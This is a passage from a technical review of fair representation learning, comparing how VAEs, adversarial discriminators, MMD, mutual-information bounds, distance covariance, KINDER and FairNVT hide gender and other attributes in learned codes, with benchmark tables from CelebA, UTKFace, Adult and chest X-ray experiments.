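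Suppose z_Y and z_R are each +1 or −1 at random, and a person is a woman exactly when the signs match. Neither a discriminator nor a vendor that receives only z_Y can do better than guessing gender, so the encoder's adversarial loss is at its minimum. But a vendor who also receives z_R can determine gender exactly, and the conditional mutual information is at its maximum of 0.693 nats.

The constant isn't constant either. H(â|z_R) depends on the encoder, and the term that controls z_R rewards the encoder for raising it.

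### Scores against earlier models

*CAD-VAE* appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Its comparison covers the Flexibly Fair VAE, FADES and four other models. Of those four, GVAE and ODVAE split the code. GVAE uses adversaries to stop information leaking between the parts, and ODVAE gives the parts perpendicular priors. FairDisCo and FairFactorVAE instead try to make the whole code independent of the sensitive attribute a. The label is Smiling on CelebA and being over 35 on UTKFace, and a is gender in both. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences between genders in true positive rate and false positive rate.

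| Model | CelebA accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap | UTKFace accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 89.2% | 0.076 | 0.072 | 76.6% | 0.269 | 0.201 |
| GVAE | 91.9% | 0.047 | 0.131 | 81.9% | 0.204 | 0.197 |
| ODVAE | 88.6% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 73.6% | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| FairDisCo | 83.9% | 0.074 | 0.051 | 76.6% | 0.266 | 0.200 |
| FairFactorVAE | 91.4% | 0.055 | 0.136 | 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.134 |
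| FADES | 91.8% | 0.034 | 0.135 | 81.2% | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| CAD-VAE, 2025 version | 92.3% | 0.021 | 0.112 | 81.7% | 0.045 | 0.137 |
| CAD-VAE, 2026 version | 93.9% | 0.021 | 0.065 | 82.8% | 0.045 | 0.137 |

The 2026 version of CAD-VAE has the best accuracy and the smallest equalized odds gap on both datasets and on two others, one of cats and dogs and one of coloured digits. It does not have the smallest parity gap on any of the four. This may be partly because every model was tuned for equalized odds.

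Between the two versions, CAD-VAE's accuracy rose on all four datasets and its parity gap fell on three, while every figure for the other six models stayed the same. *CAD-VAE* doesn't explain the change. On CelebA, CAD-VAE's parity gap was larger than the Flexibly Fair VAE's in the 2025 version and is smaller in the 2026 version. FADES also looks better in its own paper, where its parity gap on UTKFace is 0.102 at 80.2% accuracy, which would be the smallest gap in the UTKFace columns above.

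On a harder version of the coloured digits, where colour matches class for 95% of the training images, CAD-VAE did best on all three measures. Its accuracy was 86.7%, against 80.7% for FairFactorVAE and 78.2% for FADES. Its parity gap was 0.167, and the next smallest was 0.201, for FADES.

The 2025 version also reports results for Attractive, a label tied much more closely to gender than Smiling is. CAD-VAE had an accuracy of 77.3% and a parity gap of 0.290, compared with 74.9% and 0.310 for the Flexibly Fair VAE. The classifier in these tests receives only z_Y, so the gap would be zero if z_Y were independent of gender, as the design intends. A gap of 0.290 means that, if the two gender groups are the same size, an attacker could predict gender from z_Y with at least 64.5% accuracy.

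To test image quality, *CAD-VAE* swaps z_Y and z_A between random faces, decodes the results, and reports how much FID and the Inception Score change. The Inception Score is high when a trained classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. A second test gradually mixes the latent parts of two faces instead of swapping them. Lower reported values are better in both tests.

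| Model | FID change, swapped | FID change, mixed | Inception Score change, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-VAE | 1.07 | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| FADES | 1.17 | 2.36 | 2.38 |
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 1.41 | 2.79 | 3.83 |
| GVAE | 3.71 | 4.02 | 3.15 |
| FairFactorVAE | 6.24 | 7.12 | 5.38 |
| ODVAE | 14.65 | 15.89 | 6.11 |

A small change can mean that the swapped faces look realistic, or that the decoder mostly ignores z_Y and z_A, so swapping them has little effect. The example pictures suggest that CAD-VAE's decoder does use them. Replacing both z_A and z_R adds make-up to women and moustaches to men, while replacing z_A alone gives a less natural change. But these are selected examples, and the difference of 0.10 between CAD-VAE and FADES on swapped faces is too small to conclude much from.

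The 2025 version also tests which terms matter when CAD-VAE is added to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify photographs of people. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 70% with every term, 20% without the opponents' term and 24% without the term that controls z_R, so on this task the two terms are effective only together.

### Does the shared part let the attribute back in?

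FD-VAE gives the most direct answer, because Park and colleagues tested the shared part with and without a filter. Adding it unfiltered raised accuracy from 60.3% to 67.1%, but it also raised the equal opportunity gap from 1.8 to 19.8 points. This removed the fairness benefit of separating the parts and left a larger gap than the Flexibly Fair VAE's 15.0. New classifiers predicted gender from the shared part with 68.9% accuracy, slightly higher than from the part meant for gender (67.3%).

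The filter closed the gap again and kept a little over half of the accuracy gain. But it is a form of ordinary censoring, done by whoever builds the classifier. That person needs gender labels and has to want a fair result, so the claim that nobody has to trust the vendor no longer holds.

The classification tests in FADES and CAD-VAE do not address this question, because the classifier gets z_Y but not z_R. Their fairness scores therefore apply only when the shared information is discarded, even though both methods train their own classifiers to predict y from z_Y and z_R together. Neither paper reports the accuracy and fairness gaps of a classifier that uses both.

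If z_Y is independent of gender and z_R, a classifier that uses both parts gives a weaker guarantee, that men and women with the same z_R get positive predictions at the same rate. Suppose z_R records only whether someone has a moustache, which 30% of men and no women have, and the classifier accepts 80% of people with a moustache and 50% of everyone else. It then accepts 59% of men and 50% of women, and the 9-point gap comes entirely from the moustache.

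Whether that gap is acceptable depends on whether the moustache is relevant to the decision. A classifier that detects facial hair would be useless without it, but the moustache is only a sign of gender when the decision is who gets a job interview. Equalized odds doesn't settle this either, because a moustache reveals gender even among people with the same label. Park and colleagues prefer equalized odds to parity because the share of positive labels differs between the groups, but the unfiltered shared part did badly on equalized odds.

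An encoder can't tell a legitimate connection from a stereotype in the labels. It puts a feature in z_R because the feature is correlated with both y and a in the training data, and either one can produce that correlation. Jang and Wang, like *CAD-VAE*, present it as an advantage that their method needs no expert knowledge of how the features are related. For fairness this is also a drawback, because nobody has decided which shared features a classifier may use.

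The shared part also makes the code specific to one label. FD-VAE, FADES and CAD-VAE all need y while the encoder trains, because what counts as shared depends on the label. A moustache belongs in z_R if the label is Attractive, and in z_A if the label is whether the head is turned to the left. A vendor who wanted to predict a new label would need a new encoder. The Flexibly Fair VAE doesn't have this restriction, but it has no shared part for features like the moustache.

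## Penalties that need no discriminator

Most models that split the code still train a discriminator. Other methods replace it with a formula that measures how strongly z depends on a. The encoder lowers this measure by ordinary gradient descent, with no second network to update as the encoder changes.

### Comparing the two groups' codes

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, gave a to both the encoder and the decoder of a VAE. Their model (VFAE) assumes that z and a are independent, which encourages the encoder to leave a out. The trained codes can still depend on a, particularly when a is correlated with the label y. VFAE therefore subtracts a weighted penalty from its training objective, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups' codes:

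MMD = average of k within group 0 + average of k within group 1 − 2 × average of k across the groups

k(z,z′) = exp(−γ ‖z − z′‖²)

The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two codes are. It is 1 for identical codes and approaches 0 as they move apart. If both groups' codes have the same distribution, a pair from different groups is as similar on average as a pair from the same group, and the three terms cancel. With this kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

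Suppose z has one coordinate and γ = 1. Half of the men have z = −1 and half have z = +1, while every woman has z = 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a penalty that compared only the means would be zero. The average similarity is 0.509 among men, 1 among women, and 0.368 between a man and a woman. The MMD is 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.773, so this penalty pushes the encoder to bring the men's codes together or spread the women's out.

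If γ is too large, the encoder gets almost no gradient from the MMD when the groups are easiest to tell apart, as also happens with a discriminator that is too strong. If all men had one code and all women another, a distance δ apart, the MMD would be 2 − 2 exp(−γδ²). With γ = 1, its slope is 1.47 at δ = 1 but about 0.0000000003 at δ = 5. A common remedy is to sum kernels of several widths.

A kernel that is too wide misses fine differences. If the men's codes are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and the women's are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, the MMD is close to zero, but an attacker who checks the second decimal can always identify the sex. The noise in a VAE's code would hide a difference this small if the attacker gets only one sample.

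Comparing all pairs in a batch of M faces requires computing about M² kernel values. To save time, Louizos and colleagues compute 500 random cosine functions (random Fourier features) of each code and average them within each group. They use the squared distance between the two averages to approximate the MMD.

### An upper bound on what the code reveals

Moyer and colleagues derive their penalty from the identity I(x;z) = I(a;z) + I(x;z|a). Rearranging it and expanding the last term gives

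I(a;z) = I(x;z) − H(x|a) + H(x|z,a)

Nobody can compute H(x|z,a), the uncertainty about the photograph that remains when both code and attribute are known. But a conditional decoder's average error in nats, −E[log p(x|z,a)], can never be smaller than it. Therefore

I(a;z) ≤ I(x;z) − E[log p(x|z,a)] − H(x|a)

The first term measures how much information the code holds about the input. It equals the average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)), where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The second term is the reconstruction error. H(x|a) depends only on the data, so it does not affect training.

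Suppose it takes 100 nats to identify a photograph once the gender is known. If the code holds 95 nats about the photograph and the conditional decoder's error is 5.2 nats, the total is 100.2 nats, so the code can hold at most 0.2 nats about gender.

The discriminator gives a lower bound on I(a;z), so a weak discriminator makes a leaking code look safe. A weak decoder makes the upper bound too high, which causes unnecessary compression but doesn't hide a leak. However, the upper bound cannot show that a code of photographs is safe, because H(x|a) is unknown. A decoder that treats pixels as independent can also have an error hundreds of nats above H(x|z,a), while gender carries at most 0.693 nats.

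Adding this penalty, with weight λ, to a VAE with a conditional decoder gives an objective that averages to

(1 + λ) × (E[log p(x|z,a)] − I(x;z)) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction and compression terms are both multiplied by 1 + λ, so raising λ doesn't change the balance between them. It only reduces the relative weight of matching the codes to the prior. If training could compute every term exactly, the result would be close to an ordinary conditional VAE. In the MNIST study by Wang and colleagues, the digit could still be recovered 84% of the time when a conditional decoder was used alone.

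In practice, a larger λ also penalises anything that separates faces clearly, much as a β-VAE does, because Moyer and colleagues cannot compute q(z) and instead use the average KL divergence between the encodings of pairs of faces in a batch. This average can be far too large. If a coordinate has μ = +1 for half of the faces, μ = −1 for the rest, and σ = 0.5, it holds at most 0.693 nats of information about the face, but the pairwise average is 4 nats.

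The main tests used a version that also predicts y, in which λ does change the balance. They compared it with VFAE and an adversarial method that Xie and colleagues published in 2017. The attackers were new networks with up to three hidden layers, trained on the finished codes. The sensitive attribute was gender on Adult and age on German, a set of 1,000 credit records.

| Method | Attacker accuracy, Adult | Task accuracy, Adult | Attacker accuracy, German | Task accuracy, German |
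|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 0.675 | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| VFAE | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.720 |
| Adversarial | 0.888 | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.698 | 0.710 |

On Adult, the upper bound removed much more information about the sensitive attribute than VFAE or the adversarial method without lowering task accuracy, but it still left a large leak. When an attacker's accuracy exceeds the majority rate, the difference divided by the minority group's share is the smallest parity gap its predictions can have. For the upper bound, the attacker's accuracy of 0.776 implies a gap of at least 0.101 / 0.325, or 0.31, compared with 0.64 for VFAE and 0.66 for the adversarial method. The German dataset is too small for its results to show much.

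Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the adversarial results that Xie and colleagues had published, and their own figures were much worse. In their runs, the encoder and discriminator got stuck in local minima where the discriminator predicted gender badly but an attacker trained afterwards predicted it easily. They acknowledge that they may have built a stronger attacker by accident. With logistic regression as the attacker, they did reproduce the result published in the original VFAE paper.

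They object to a second optimisation problem that they think this task doesn't need, but they don't conclude that adversarial training is always worse. In the optimal case it can do as well as their method, and they expect it to be easier or less restrictive in some settings.

### Distance covariance

Distance covariance measures dependence without a kernel width. For three people drawn independently, with codes and attributes (z,a), (z′,a′) and (z″,a″), its square is

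E[‖z−z′‖ |a−a′|] + E‖z−z′‖ E|a−a′| − 2 E[‖z−z′‖ |a−a″|]

This measure is zero exactly when z and a are independent. In the earlier example, with the men at ±1, the women at 0 and groups of equal size, it is 0.5 + 0.375 − 0.75 = 0.125. If all the men shared one code and all the women shared another at distance δ from it, the measure would be δ/4, so the gradient would be the same however far apart the groups were. *Deep Fair Learning* uses this measure as its penalty, and its CelebA scores were close to those of two older adversarial methods. The paper notes that the measure works for both categorical and continuous attributes, so age could be entered in years instead of as "young" or "old".

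FairDisCo, which had the smallest parity gap but the lowest accuracy for Smiling in *CAD-VAE*'s comparison, comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*. It is a VAE whose encoder and decoder both receive a. Its penalty has the same name but a different definition, the squared difference between two densities:

∫ Σ | p(z,a) − p(z) p(a) |² dz, summed over the values of a

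A VAE encodes each face as a Gaussian, so this integral has an exact formula in terms of μ and σ, and training doesn't have to sample codes to estimate it.

This penalty's size depends heavily on the code's length. If every σ is 1 and there are two groups, the integral of the squared difference between the groups' densities can't exceed about 0.00008 for 8 coordinates, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for 100. The penalty's weight therefore has to change with the code's length and with σ. Liu and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 billion for codes of 8 coordinates.

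With gender hidden on the Adult dataset, FairDisCo had a parity gap of 0.0064. Its AUC for predicting income was about 15% higher than that of the Flexibly Fair VAE, the best competitor with a similar gap (0.0110). A random forest attacker predicted gender with an AUC of 0.503, almost exactly chance. Liu and colleagues ran each setting ten times. They attribute the Flexibly Fair VAE's weaker result to the difficulty of training its discriminator.

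They also argue that the upper bounds used by other methods limit the useful content of z along with the attribute. This is true of a bound with only the compression term, but the bound of Moyer and colleagues also has a reconstruction term, which rewards the encoder for keeping useful content.

Equalized odds requires a version of the measure conditional on y, which needs more memory. According to *DISCO* (2025), calculating it directly needs a table with n³ entries for a batch of n, but rearranging the algebra reduces this to the order of n². For a batch of 256, that is about 65,000 entries instead of 17 million. *Fairness via Independence* (2024) applies both versions to a classifier's predictions instead of a code. This makes that classifier fairer but doesn't guarantee that the next classifier a vendor trains will be fair.

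### Projecting the attribute out

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, work on the output of any encoder, with no decoder and no penalty. Their method, published in November 2026, has four steps:

1. Turn each encoder output into random Fourier features, as in the fast version of MMD.
2. Keep a running average of the features for each group.
3. Find the directions in which the group averages differ from the overall average.
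4. Remove those directions from every face's features and pass on the rest.

With two groups, the basic version removes a single direction, which makes the groups' average features equal. The procedure uses the attribute labels only to find the directions, so new faces don't need labels.

Mogharabin and colleagues prove that removing such directions makes the codes fully independent of group if each group's codes are produced by applying a group-specific linear map and shift to a shared variable that is unrelated to group. For example, if men's codes were women's codes moved a fixed distance in one direction, removing that direction would hide gender completely.

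When real codes differ in other ways, equal averages are a weak guarantee. For example, removing one direction from 100 random features of a two-number code almost always leaves enough information to work out both numbers, and so everything they reveal about gender. Cerrato and colleagues found this weakness in networks without noise. Versions of KINDER that also match covariances and higher moments remove more directions, but according to the paper, the guarantee covers only the statistics that KINDER matches.

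The main tests score classifiers by accuracy and by gaps between groups, without an attacker trained on the cleaned features. On CelebA, with a pretrained image encoder called I-JEPA, the gap score averages four fairness measures, in points:

| Method | Accuracy | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 91.1% | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| INLP, repeated linear projection | 85.7% | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| RLACE, projection found with a linear adversary | 91.8% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
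| KINDER | 92.2% | 6.3 | 2.3 |

KINDER was the most accurate, but it barely changed the gender gap. One reason may be that Mogharabin and colleagues chose its settings by validation performance on the task, not by fairness. The fairness gain was larger on Moji, a set of short texts, where the largest gap in true positive rate fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points while accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%.

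On hospital records, a classifier trained together with KINDER had 92.0% accuracy and a race gap of 15.4 points, compared with 91.9% and 23.2 points for the original model. When a new linear classifier was trained on the cleaned features, accuracy fell to 80.6% and the race gap was 22.5 points. A vendor who receives only the features and builds a simple classifier would be in this second situation.

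### Adding noise to the sensitive part

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, April 2026) starts from a frozen vision transformer, a pretrained network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It adds two sets of small trainable layers, one producing a task part from the image and the other a sensitive part. The method limits the length of the sensitive part, adds Gaussian noise to it, and gives both parts to the task classifier. Penalties reduce the overlap between the parts, the task part's dependence on a, and the classifier's parity gap. The method uses no discriminator or decoder.

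For Smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute, FairNVT had an accuracy of 93.1% and a parity gap of 9.1 points, against 89.6% and 16.4 for the same transformer without any fairness method. The smallest gap among four earlier methods was 13.6. For Big Nose, with age as the attribute, FairNVT's gap was 22.9 points, and two earlier methods had smaller gaps, 17.7 and 16.1. Since the training penalises the classifier's parity gap directly, these figures are weak evidence about the embedding. To test the embedding, Tang and colleagues trained attackers to predict gender from it in the Smiling experiment.

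| What the attacker receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task part | 68.3% |
| Sensitive part before the noise | 99.0% |
| Sensitive part after the noise | 51.7% |
| Both parts, as the classifier receives them | 52.1% |
| Both parts, averaging 5 draws of the noise | 63.6% |
| Both parts, averaging 50 draws of the noise | 92.5% |

The 52.1% figure must understate the leak, because an attacker with both parts could ignore the noisy one and reach 68.3% from the task part alone. It is also worse than always guessing the larger gender group, which makes up about 57% of CelebA's faces. A larger attacker, with ten hidden layers, did no better than 52.4%. The noise seems to have interfered with the attackers' training.

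The last row shows that repeated sampling overcomes the noise, as it does with a VAE's codes. Deleting the sensitive part would avoid this, but no ablation deletes it while keeping the other penalties, so it's unclear what the noisy part contributes. Tang and colleagues warn that the task part may not be safe to reuse for other tasks.

### Compared with a discriminator

Researchers in this area often complain that discriminators are unstable. *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (2022) uses a contrastive penalty in a VAE to avoid this instability. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, object that people choose a discriminator's design without justification. They instead compare the groups through a simple family of functions, and report that this is more stable and takes less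 computation than complex discriminators.

These claims come from people proposing a replacement. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared existing methods on equal terms, though without a decoder. One experiment tested detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays while hiding the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, sex and diagnosis went together. The encoder output only four numbers, two for the disease and two for sex, except that the discriminator worked on a single code. The attacker predicted sex from the disease part by a vote among the 30 nearest codes, with chance at 50%. The AUC comes from test images in which the link between sex and disease is reversed.

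| Method | Attacker's accuracy on sex | AUC for the disease | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 85% | 0.46 | 6 |
| Rebalanced data only | 67% | 0.84 | 2 |
| Discriminator | 69% | 0.64 | 19 |
| Discriminator, rebalanced data | 61% | 0.72 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 76% | 0.49 | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced data | 54% | 0.85 | 3 |
| MINE | 52% | 0.85 | 52 |

Distance correlation is distance covariance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, here applied to the two parts of the code. On the original data it hid sex less well than the discriminator did, which is the usual problem with split codes when the two labels, here sex and diagnosis, are correlated. Repeating the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until the correlation disappeared solved this problem, and distance correlation then did better than the discriminator. MINE also did well, but it estimates mutual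 information with a neural network that trains in alternation with the encoder, so its result doesn't support giving up a second network.

Müller and Berens also tested MMD, which did badly. In one case, an attacker recovered the hidden attribute 98% of the time. But they used MMD to match the distributions of the two parts of the code, which does not make the parts independent. Two identical parts would have an MMD of zero, even though each would reveal the other. The result is not evidence against VFAE, which uses MMD to compare the codes of two groups of people.

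The penalties are not much faster than a discriminator. In the X-ray experiment, distance correlation took 14 minutes and the discriminator 19, and on a set of retinal scans both took 11. MMD took 5 minutes on the X-rays and 9 on the retinal scans. Most of the penalties compare all pairs in a batch. For 128 faces that is 16,384 comparisons, which a graphics card can do easily.

The methods differ more in the attributes they can handle and in whether they can rebuild a face:

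| Method | Attributes it handles | Decoder | Attribute needed to encode a new face |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFAE | Two or more groups, each compared with everyone | Conditional | Yes |
| Moyer and colleagues | Any that the decoder can take as input | Conditional | No |
| FairDisCo | Two or more groups | Conditional | Yes |
| KINDER | Several attributes at once, and their combinations | None | No |
| FairNVT | Two groups in the tests | None | No |

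A discriminator can also handle many groups, or predict age in years, if it has a suitable output. Penalties that compare groups within a batch are less reliable when the groups are small. Even if two groups have the same distribution of codes, the MMD formula gives a positive value on average, of up to 1/N₀ + 1/N₁ for N₀ and N₁ faces. This limit is about 0.03 with 64 faces from each group and 0.5 with 4. KINDER's running averages reduce this problem because they combine many batches.

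KINDER and FairNVT can't reconstruct faces, so they can supply a classifier's input but can't replace a VAE. The three VAEs in the table can reconstruct faces, but their papers don't measure how well. Moyer and colleagues and Liu and colleagues show handwritten digits redrawn in the same style with another digit or colour, though some curved styles in Moyer and colleagues' examples don't transfer to straight digits. *CAD-VAE*'s image-quality comparison leaves out FairDisCo.

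Judging by their formulas, MMD and distance covariance in principle harm reconstruction no more than a discriminator does, because they penalise only differences between the groups. The pairwise penalty of Moyer and colleagues acts on everything in the code, so it may do more harm. The nearest measured case is KL censoring in the MNIST study, which lowered the ELBO more than a discriminator did. None of these papers makes the direct comparison, which would require training a conditional VAE on faces with each penalty and with a discriminator, tuning them all to the same attacker accuracy, and comparing the images.
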